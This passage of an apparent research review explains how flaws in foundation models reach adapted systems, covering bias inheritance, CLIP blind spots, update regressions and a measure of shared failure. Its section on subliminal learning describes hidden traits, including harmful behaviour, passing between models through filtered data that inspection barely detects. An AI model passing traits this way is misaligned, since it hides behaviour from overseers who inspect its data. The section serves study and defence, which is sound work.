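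Models with no common ancestor may still share training data, as those trained on The Pile did. A family tree of models would not show this link, which is becoming harder to trace. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025.

Counting models by brand can also overstate dependence. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, so two companies that both use "Qwen" may be running models with different weights, sizes and release dates. Both companies depend on the same developer, and probably on much of the same training data, but a fault in one model may not be present in the other.

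### How an update spreads

Software that calls a model on the developer's servers can get an improved version immediately. But the owner of a fine-tuned copy has to obtain the new base model and fine-tune it again, because the earlier fine-tuning was fitted to the old weights.

Repairs therefore reach some systems much later than others, or never. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the car industry, where American regulators have recalled more than 390 million vehicles since 1966 and can trace a fault in several makes of car to a common part. In 2023 the researchers knew of no equivalent for foundation models. If someone had tampered with LAION-5B, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, it was unclear who would tell the companies using Stable Diffusion in their products, let alone their customers.

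Poor documentation would make a recall harder. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation was, on average, about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had documentation with wording that indicated a program had written it.

### Updates that break things

A better model can still be worse for some of its users. If an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it may have corrected 5 answers in every 100 and spoiled none. It may also have corrected 15 and spoiled 10. The change in accuracy is only the difference between the two:

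change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. The smaller GPT-3.5 got better at this task over the same three months.

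A programming test by Chen and colleagues shows how an improvement can itself cause failures. They set 50 easy problems and sent each answer, unedited, to a program that checked whether the code worked. The success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. Once they removed the marks, 70% of the June solutions were correct. The new version would have been more useful to a person reading the answers, but software that ran them unedited would have failed in most cases.

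Companies can often postpone such changes by requesting a particular dated version of a model. This gives them time to test the newer version, but only until the developer retires the old one.

### Outages and withdrawals

Products that share a remote model also lose it at the same time. Suppose two products each use a model that is unavailable 1% of the time. If the models are separate and fail independently, both products are down together 0.01% of the time. If the products use the same model, they are down together 1% of the time. Each product is equally reliable in both cases, but a customer who keeps one as a backup for the other loses almost all of the benefit when they share a model.

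A government order caused a much longer interruption in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government, citing national security, told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) describes. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

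The documented effect on users was that they lost access to the models. This was probably less disruptive than losing an established model would have been. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week and had tightly limited access to Mythos 5 from the start, so few products can have relied on either. Still, an order aimed at one group of users cut off every user within hours. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it after the developer withdrew it.

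## How a base model's flaws reach the models adapted from it

The number of systems built on a model is the most that one of its flaws could reach. Researchers have tested the Stanford report's conjecture that every adapted model inherits its base model's flaws. They studied blind spots in image models, social bias, and traits they deliberately gave a model. Only some flaws survived adaptation, and some that seemed inherited came from the fine-tuning data.

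### What adaptation leaves in place

Suppose a developer keeps the base model unchanged and trains only a classifier on its features. Let f(x) be the features of an input x, and g the classifier. If the base model computes the same features for two inputs, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂), then g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)), and no classifier can tell the inputs apart. If the features are merely close, a linear classifier with weights w gives the two inputs scores that differ by at most

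|w · f(x₁) − w · f(x₂)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖

It can still separate them, but only with large weights, which also amplify noise.

Full fine-tuning can change the features, though it may not change the ones that cause the problem. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum w · x into a probability σ(w · x). For a training example with label y, either 0 or 1, the gradient is

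(σ(w · x) − y) x

In a linear model, the gradient for each example is a multiple of the input, so if one part of the input is zero in every fine-tuning example, plain gradient descent never changes the weight for that part.

A classifier that separates dogs from cats might learn to add 3 to its "dog" score whenever a person is in the picture, because the dogs in its first training set usually had owners beside them. If a developer then fine-tunes it on pictures without people, the 3 stays, however many pictures the developer uses. Later the classifier gets a picture of a cat with its owner. The cat alone would score −1, a 27% probability of being a dog, but the owner's presence raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%.

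In a deep network, the same weights contribute to many features, so training on pictures without people may still change how it responds to people. The linear example shows how a flaw can survive fine-tuning, but a flaw in a deep network may not.

### Why the comparison needs a control

An adapted model can have the same flaw as its base model without having inherited it. The fine-tuning data may contain the same bias, or the inputs may be hard for any model. A test for inheritance needs a control, either a model trained from scratch on the same fine-tuning data or one adapted in the same way from a different base model. If the adapted model misclassifies 30% of pictures with people in them and the control misclassifies 25%, only about 5 percentage points of the error rate are due to the base model.

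Neither control is perfect. A model trained from scratch usually makes more mistakes of every kind, and a different base model may have picked up the same flaw from the same web data.

### Blind spots in CLIP

Many systems that answer questions about pictures take their image features from CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text, and pass them to a language model. Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pictures that CLIP confuses by searching for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's features but below 0.6 in those of DINOv2, a model trained only on images. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A system got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures.

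People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and every system except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than that. A system that can't tell the pictures apart would probably score this low, since it would tend to give the same answer for both. Tong and colleagues also sorted the questions into nine kinds of visual detail. Across these nine, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two systems built on CLIP, each correlated with CLIP's own scores at above 0.7.

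The correlation rests on only nine points, and some details may be hard for every model, so it is weak evidence of inheritance. A better test is to change the base model. When Tong and colleagues replaced CLIP's features with DINOv2's in an early version of LLaVA, its score rose from 5.5% to 13.4%, and combining the two sets of features raised it to 16.7%. However, they had chosen the pairs partly because DINOv2 could separate them, which favours DINOv2. Improving the rest of the system also helped. With CLIP's features alone, LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for the earlier version at the same image resolution.

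*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) showed that one of these blind spots was not in CLIP's features. The study asked models to match two pictures to two captions that differed only in whether an object was on the left or the right. CLIP matched both pictures correctly in 1.9% of cases, while LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same CLIP image network with frozen weights, did so in 93.2%.

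The difference comes from the features each model uses. CLIP reduces a picture to a single summary before comparing it with a caption, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives separate features for 576 patches of the picture. Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 twice with a lighter method. The version given all the patch features scored 68.9%, and the version given only the summary scored 8.7%. The patch features evidently contained the left-right information that the summary had lost. An adapted system is therefore limited by the features it receives, which may hold more information than the base model's answers suggest.

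Some of the blind spots remained. Using a different scoring method on the questions from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 got 36% of pairs right and CLIP got 14%. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *As Firm As Their Foundations* that errors deliberately induced in CLIP can also carry over to downstream systems.

### Bias that survives fine-tuning

Salman and colleagues found the clearest evidence of inherited bias by comparing fine-tuned image classifiers with ones trained from scratch. A model pretrained on ImageNet tends to label an image "tennis ball" if it contains a yellow circle and "chain-link fence" if it contains a pattern of crossed wires. The researchers fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that include neither tennis balls nor fences. When they pasted the circle or the wire pattern onto the test pictures, the fine-tuned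 model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes. The predictions of a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not, so the sensitivity must have come from ImageNet.

They found something similar with faces. They trained a model to sort faces into young and old, using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. The model learned to treat men as older. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half young and half old. It was still more likely to call a man old, whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network. Adding men to the fine-tuning data, balanced by age, did not remove the bias when they retrained only the last layer.

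In a further experiment, Salman and colleagues added an artificial cue to some of the pretraining pictures. Less of the sensitivity to this cue carried over when they fine-tuned the whole network than when they froze the earlier layers. Fine-tuning the whole network on pictures in which the cue appeared equally often in every class could remove the sensitivity entirely, but this did not work with the earlier layers frozen.

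### Bias that comes from the fine-tuning data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a different conclusion about language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies. For each occupation, they measured

bias = (share of "she" biographies classified correctly) / (share of "he" biographies classified correctly)

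A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For surgeons it was about 0.77, meaning the model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he" as when they had used "she". The researchers had removed the pronouns, so the model must have relied on other words.

They then tried to repair the base model before fine-tuning it, by subtracting the directions in the word features that separate male from female terms. This reduced the base model's bias, measured by how strongly it linked each occupation with "he" or "she", but had almost no effect on the fine-tuned classifier. Even when they subtracted 50 times the usual amount, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

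The control was a network with random starting weights and therefore no pretraining. After training on the biographies, its bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the pretrained model's, so most of the bias must have come from the biographies. A statistical analysis supported this. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher. A change in the base model's bias as large as the one the repair made for nurses was associated with a difference of only 0.5% in the ratio.

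Pretraining mattered more when Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. They measured how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned particular groups, such as gay or Jewish people. When they deleted every comment that mentioned these groups from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model remained biased in nearly the same way as before, with a correlation of 0.93. For the model without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. The pretrained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. It had presumably learned this from how people use the word online, and nothing in the fine-tuning data corrected it.

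### How both findings can be right

The experiments differ in what the fine-tuning data contained. CIFAR-10 has no fences, so fine-tuning was unlikely to change the network's response to them. The biographies contained the same stereotypes as the pretraining text. When a bias has two sources, removing one may change very little, which is why repairing RoBERTa did not help. Deleting the comments about particular groups made the Wikipedia data more like CIFAR-10 in this respect, and inheritance from the pretrained model became visible.

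*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also fits this account. It reports that fine-tuned image models can inherit bias, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with almost no loss of accuracy.

Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the pattern of bias hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). They suggest that the model can still learn stereotypes from the wording of the biographies, which balancing doesn't change. Correcting a dataset may therefore be harder for text than for pictures, where researchers can more easily choose examples that lack a particular cue.

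### Bias in models adapted by prompting

These studies used fine-tuned models, but many companies now adapt a model by prompting alone. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on sentences that mention two people by occupation, where the model must decide which one a pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this difference first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, and then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt, with or without solved examples.

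The correlation between the two sets of differences was at least 0.94 for every model. In a separate test it was at least 0.98 for age, though for some models it was only moderate for religion (0.69) and nationality (0.42). The correlation for gender stayed at 0.90 or more when the number and content of the solved examples varied.

A high correlation means that the same occupations stay biased in the same direction, but the bias can still shrink. Halving every difference would give a correlation of exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the gender bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points with a plain prompt, though the pattern across occupations barely changed.

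The bias before prompting and the bias after it were both measured in the same set of weights, so a strong relationship between them is unsurprising. Sivakumar and colleagues don't claim that the first caused the second. The most useful control would be to give the same prompt to a different base model. That model might well show a similar pattern, because Llama 3 8B's biases matched real differences in how many men and women work in each occupation, and any model trained on web text could learn those differences.

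### Repairing the base model or the adapted one

Repairing the base model is attractive because developers would need to do it only once. The attempt by Steed and colleagues failed, but their method changed only the word features, so a different repair might still work. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin and colleagues (2020) instead retrained the language model with an objective that penalised bias. They then fine-tuned it for a new task without further precautions, and the final model was less biased than one made from the unrepaired model. They tried this on hate speech, toxic comments, occupations and pronouns. A repair therefore seems more likely to last if it changes how the whole network processes text.

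A successful repair to the base model doesn't help companies that have already fine-tuned their own copies until they replace them, and new fine-tuning data can bring the bias back. Repairs made after adaptation can target the bias that affects users, but every company has to make its own, and they work better with some adaptation methods than others. Image classifiers improved when researchers could retrain the whole network on suitable examples. For prompted models, where the weights stay fixed, Sivakumar and colleagues tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

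### Hospital signatures in pathology models

In medicine, a base model can cause problems by encoding information irrelevant to diagnosis. Pathology foundation models turn microscope images of tissue into features, which researchers use to train classifiers for diseases such as cancer. Kömen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the features also encode which hospital a sample came from. Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, so the images can differ even when the disease is the same.

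This could lead to wrong diagnoses. Suppose, for example, that a training set contains 1,000 samples from each of two hospitals. At a specialist cancer centre, 80% of the samples are cancerous, and at a general hospital 20% are. A classifier that ignores the tissue and labels every sample from the cancer centre cancerous and every sample from the general hospital healthy would be right 80% of the time. If half of each hospital's later samples are cancerous, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. Every classifier trained on these features could take this shortcut.

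The shortcut helps the classifier during training only when the hospital predicts the diagnosis in the labelled data. If both hospitals supplied the same proportion of cancerous samples, recognising the hospital would not help. The base model's flaw therefore creates a risk of error, and the data used for adaptation helps determine whether the error occurs. A fair test would use samples from hospitals absent from the training set and compare classifiers built on several base models.

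### Hidden traits that pass through unrelated data

A flaw can also spread from one adapted model to another with the same base. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, and had it write unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on what remained. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. They reported the same effect with harmful behaviour, and when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers. The effect was mostly absent when the teacher and student had different base models.

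van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with new traits. Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences, and a control student trained on sequences from a teacher without the trait. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the control named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers. The student of a teacher told to love him did so in about 78%.

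Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier trained to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The effect was weaker, however, in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. Even in Qwen, some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite, as happened with elephants, dogs and tigers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect on eight further tasks, also with Qwen, and describes a way to detect and prevent it without making the student worse at the task.

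A trait can even pass from one model to another through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own answers, scored by a second model with a hidden preference. The student picked up the preference. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the scoring model had the same preference but a different base model.

### Why shared starting weights matter

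Cloud and colleagues supported their result with a proof. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J lists how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

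Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change on its first step, and it moves partly towards it whenever that change affects the outputs at all. The subject of the training data doesn't matter.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, and J, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, is (2, 1). If the teacher's weights change by (0.1, 0.3), its output rises by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights then change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0.1, 0.05). Both of the student's weights increase, as the teacher's did, even though the student learned from the teacher only through that one output.

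If the two models start from different weights, much of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to the trait. The student's outputs also depend on its weights in a different way, so there is no reason to expect its step to follow Δ.

As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the proof covers only small changes near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run. They used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, using only random noise as input.

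Over 100 repetitions, the student recognised an average of 55% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on one. Its training steps pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the effect added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well.

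The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments with language models, because in many of them the teacher received only a prompt and its weights never changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for this case. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's features:

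v = average features with the trait prompt − average features with a neutral prompt

Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's features in a similar direction. Cancelling this shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. Removing v from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented almost all transfer to the student.

This also suggests why the base model matters, since the same direction can mean different things in different models. Blank and colleagues compared Qwen with OLMo, an open model from another developer. Steering OLMo in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written under the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the teacher works almost like a random network that scrambles its trait into the numbers, and a student can recover the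 trait only if it scrambles things in the same way.

### How easily the hidden trait disappears

Most experiments with open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of light fine-tuning. It keeps the original grid of weights W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller grids:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r determines how many new numbers there are, and α scales the change. For a 768 by 768 grid, a rank of 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

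Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that hidden traits transferred best at intermediate LoRA ranks and not at all with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning. But low-rank training isn't always necessary, because Kitkana and Arora found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small network. OpenAI has not explained how its fine-tuning service worked, so it is unclear how far these results apply to Cloud and colleagues' experiments with GPT models.

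How often an inherited trait appears can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, placing Qwen's default instructions at the top of every example. When tested with the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The rate was 19.9% when the instructions introduced the student as ChatGPT and 12.9% when there were no instructions. A company that wrote its own instructions might therefore see little of the trait, but a test under one set of instructions would not rule it out under another.

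### When a flaw persists, fades or is replaced

Flaws are most likely to persist when adaptation leaves the relevant features unchanged and the new system depends on them. Linear probing never changes the features. Prompting can shift them but doesn't change the weights that compute them. Full fine-tuning can also leave these features in place if its examples never include the cue that causes the error. However, the experiments with LLaVA show that a developer can sometimes avoid a flaw without retraining the base model, by drawing on features that the base model doesn't use for its own output.

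A flaw tends to fade when the fine-tuning data contradicts it and the developer retrains the whole network. How much it fades also depends on the model, in ways that are still unclear. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that two models pretrained on very large datasets changed less in fine-tuning and kept more of their gender bias than ResNet-18, a small network that mostly took on the bias of the new data. Salman and colleagues found nearly the opposite. After full fine-tuning, ResNet-18 was more sensitive to their artificial cue than the other networks they tried. The type of flaw may matter as much as the size of the network.

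Replacement happens when the fine-tuning data has its own bias, as with ResNet18 and the occupation classifier. The adapted model may then look as if it inherited the bias, even if a model trained from scratch would have learned the same bias.

Starting from a base model can also reduce a flaw. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examines image models that rely too much on where an object appears in the picture. Fine-tuned models relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch, and were more accurate.

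## Measuring whether systems fail the same people

Two systems can inherit the same flaw from a base model and still fail different people, because each also makes mistakes of its own. Researchers have to compare several systems' results for the same people to find out whether the failures coincide. In their 2022 paper *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure for this and used it to test what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often.

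### From one system's failures to H

The measure starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system failed that person and 0 if it didn't. A failure can be a rejection, such as a declined job application, or a mistake, such as a wrong prediction about a loan. A rejection can be correct, as when every law firm turns down an applicant who hasn't passed the bar exam. Bommasani and colleagues count mistakes in their experiments.

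A system's failure rate is the average of its column. A person experiences systemic failure if their whole row consists of 1s, and the systemic failure rate is the share of people in that position. This rate goes up whenever the systems get less accurate, even if they have no tendency to fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide it by the rate they would expect if the systems failed independently:

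H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ are the failure rates of the k systems.

Suppose two systems each fail 100 of the same 1,000 people, or 10%. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail about 10% × 10% = 1% of people, or 10. H is 1 if both systems fail the same 10 people, 4 if they fail the same 40, and 10 if they fail the same 100. If they fail only 5 of the same people, H is 0.5, which means that the systems tend to fail different people and each is a better backup for the other than chance would predict.

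H does not measure how much harm the systems do. If two systems each fail 90% of people independently, H is 1, even though 81% of people have no system that works for them.

For two systems with the same failure rate p, H is closely related to the correlation r between their columns:

H = 1 + r(1 − p)/p

In the example with 40 shared failures, r is 0.33.

H can exceed 1 even when the systems share no component, because cases that are hard for any system also raise it. Jo and colleagues found that apparent excess agreement between models can shrink or disappear when the null model accounts for how hard each case is. Comparing two sets of systems on the same people therefore gives better evidence about sharing than a single value of H.

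### Why H is hard to compare across error rates

Two systems can't both fail more people than the better one fails alone. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives this as a standard bound: the probability that both fail is at most the smaller of their two failure rates. Dividing by the product of the rates shows that H for two systems can't exceed 1 divided by the larger rate. The ceiling therefore rises as the systems become more accurate. These are the figures for 1,000 people and two equally accurate systems:

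| Each system fails | Failed by both if independent | Most that both could fail | Highest possible H | H if 40% of each system's failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people | 250 | 500 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 100 people | 10 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 people | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 40 |

In the last column, the same proportion of overlap gives an H below 1 for inaccurate systems and 40 for accurate ones. Adding systems raises the maximum H further, to 100 for three systems that each fail 10% of people.

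The problem is easy to see in real data. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give failure rates for commercial speech-recognition systems, from which H can be worked out:

| Dataset | Failure rates of the three systems | Failed by all three | H | Excess over independence | Share of the best system's failures that all three share |
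|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | about 260 | 1.0 points | 53% |
| DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | about 4.9 | 10.2 points | 59% |

H is more than 50 times as high for FLUENT as for DIGIT, but the excess in percentage points is ten times as high for DIGIT, and the share of the best system's failures is about the same for both. Toups and colleagues found a similar reversal within a single set of face pictures. When they measured overlap as a ratio, the models' failures overlapped most on pictures whose emotion human labellers agreed about, but when they measured it as a difference, the overlap was greatest on pictures the labellers disagreed about.

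Bommasani and colleagues still had a good reason to use a ratio. They wanted a measure that would draw attention to shared failures in highly accurate systems, where a good average could hide a few people whom every system fails. In their experiments with foundation models, they also found almost no linear relationship between H and accuracy (R² was at most 0.06). That supports comparisons within those experiments, but it doesn't remove the ceiling, which matters most when error rates are far apart.

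Some alternatives don't depend on the failure rates in this way, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of failures in systems made of several AI agents, favours them. A standard one is the odds ratio, which is the number of people both systems fail times the number neither fails, divided by the number only the first fails times the number only the second fails. In the example with 40 shared failures, each system fails 60 people alone and neither fails the other 840, so the odds ratio is (40 × 840) / (60 × 60), or about 9.3. Like H, the odds ratio is 1 when failures are independent, but it has no ceiling that depends on accuracy.

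### The version for groups

H requires a record of what every system did to each person. Researchers don't need to see inside the systems to collect this, but they do need to match one person's results across companies, which privacy constraints can make difficult or impossible. Some systems also never meet the same people, such as recruitment tools used in different states. For these cases, Bommasani and colleagues define a group version that needs only each system's failure rate for each group:

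H_group = Σ W(g) × p₁(g) × … × pₖ(g) / (p₁ × … × pₖ)

Here pᵢ(g) is system i's failure rate for group g, and W(g) is the weight given to that group, which is set in three ways. Average weights are proportional to group size, uniform weights are equal for every group, and worst-group weights count only the group with the highest product of failure rates.

Suppose that 800 people belong to a majority and 200 to a minority. Two systems each fail 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority, so each fails 10% of people overall. The product of their failure rates is 0.0025 for the majority and 0.09 for the minority, and the denominator, the product of their overall failure rates, is 0.01.

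| Weights | Calculation | H_group |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.01 | 2.0 |
| Uniform | (0.5 × 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.09) / 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Worst group | 0.09 / 0.01 | 9.0 |

Average weights best reflect the population as a whole, but they can hide what happens to a small group. Uniform and worst-group weights make this easier to see, but their baseline is less natural. With these weights, the measure can be above 1 even for a single system. In the example, one system alone would have a worst-group value of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, because it fails the minority three times as often as it fails people in general.

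The group version can't show which individuals the systems fail, because it multiplies the systems' failure rates within each group, as if they failed people independently there. If two systems each fail 10% of every group and both fail the same 40 people in 1,000, H is 4 for individuals but 1 for groups. H for individuals can also be lower than H for groups. If the systems in the example with a minority had the same failure rates in each group but never failed the same person, H for individuals would be 0, while all three group values would stay the same.

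### Sharing training data

Bommasani and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on training data, using German Credit, which describes 1,000 credit contracts, and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. For German Credit, one model predicted whether a person's loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether the loan amount was above 2,000. For the census, three models predicted whether someone was employed, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance.

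They trained the models in two ways. In the "fixed" condition, they drew one sample of n people and trained every model on it. In the "disjoint" condition, they drew a separate sample of n people for each model. Every model had the same amount of training data in both conditions, and all the samples came from the same population. For each n, they ran 25 trials, with five samples and five training runs per sample.

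The models did different tasks, so in the fixed condition they were trained on data about the same people but learned to predict different things about them. In the census experiment, a systemic failure meant that the models got a person's employment, income and insurance all wrong. This is quite different from several employers rejecting one applicant, where every system makes nearly the same decision.

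Sharing the sample generally raised H across three datasets (the third is in the paper's appendix) and four types of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted trees and small neural networks. The error rates in the two conditions were almost identical, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. The ceiling on H can't explain the difference in H, because similar error rates mean similar ceilings. Difficult cases probably don't explain it either, since both conditions included them.

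In some cases, though, H was about the same in both conditions, or higher when the samples were separate. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this partly to chance in training and to unstable counts of systemic failures. When few shared failures are expected, one more can change H substantially. Two systems that each fail 10% of 200 people would share only two failures on average if their failures were independent, and each additional shared failure raises H by 0.5.

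The experiment may also understate how much separate data would help in practice. Samples drawn from the same survey share its gaps and errors. If two banks trained models on records they had each collected themselves, those models might have less in common than the models in the disjoint condition did.

### Why a shared sample can matter

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, give a theoretical reason why models trained on one sample fail the same people. Suppose that some qualified applicants belong to a rare group that makes up a share p of the population. The chance that a random sample of n people contains none of them is

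(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 100, the chance that a sample misses the group is about 37%. If several models are trained on the same sample and it misses the group, none of them has evidence about the group, and all of them may reject its members. If two models have separate samples, the chance that both samples miss the group is 0.37², or about 13%.

With 500 people in each sample, the chance of missing the group is 0.7%, so it matters much less whether the models share a sample. This fits the experiments, in which the fixed and disjoint conditions gave increasingly similar results as the samples grew. But the theory concerns several models doing the same task, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether rare groups caused their results.

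Cohen and colleagues distinguish this from failures caused by randomness in training, such as random starting weights. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can produce a model that is right about a person the earlier one got wrong, but it won't reliably do so if the data contain nothing that would help.

In more recent work with language models, sharing a training sample had a small effect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studies 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, using small classifiers (probes) trained for each model. Training logistic regression probes on separate halves of the data instead of the same data lowered the correlation between their errors by only 0.043. For two probes that are each wrong 20% of the time, that would lower H by about 0.17. Simpler probes, based on average features, showed no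 reduction.

The effect of sharing is at most 0.043, because halving the data also made the logistic probes slightly less accurate. The probes used features that large models had learned, so they may have depended less on the exact training examples than the small models in the 2022 experiments did.

### Individuals and racial groups

For the census data, Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the group version of H across nine racial categories. It stayed close to 1 with average and uniform weights and hardly changed with the size of the training sample. H for individuals was consistently higher and varied more. An audit of race alone would have shown little sign of shared failure, even though all the models failed the same people more often than chance predicts.

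Part of this gap comes from how the group version is calculated. With average weights, it differs from 1 only when groups have different failure rates, and it isn't very sensitive to those differences. If two systems each fail 9% of one group and 11% of another group of equal size, H_group is only 1.01. So a value near 1 can occur even when the disparity is one many people would consider unfair.

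### Sharing a foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text to test model sharing. They reasoned that two systems share more when adaptation changes less of the base model. If the hypothesis is right, H should be highest for linear probing, followed by BitFit, full fine-tuning and training from scratch.

The images came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One model predicted whether the person was wearing earrings and another whether they were wearing a necklace. The researchers made each pair of models by probing CLIP, fine-tuning it, or training a network with the same design from random weights. Both tasks used the same photographs, so the researchers could measure H for individual pictures as well as for groups defined by hair colour or whether the person had a beard.

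The text experiment used four datasets: film reviews, news articles, questions from Yahoo and posts that might contain hate speech. The researchers adapted RoBERTa to each by probing, BitFit or fine-tuning, and did not train a version from scratch. Because the four datasets had no people in common, the researchers used software to sort the texts into two groups by gender and calculated only the group version of the measure. The text results can show whether all four systems tended to do worse for the same gender, but not whether they failed the same people. In both experiments, the researchers repeated each method with five random seeds.

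| | Predicted order of H, highest first | Observed order |
|---|---|---|
| Images (CLIP) | Probing, fine-tuning, from scratch | From scratch, probing, fine-tuning |
| Text (RoBERTa) | Probing, BitFit, fine-tuning | Probing, then BitFit and fine-tuning about equal |

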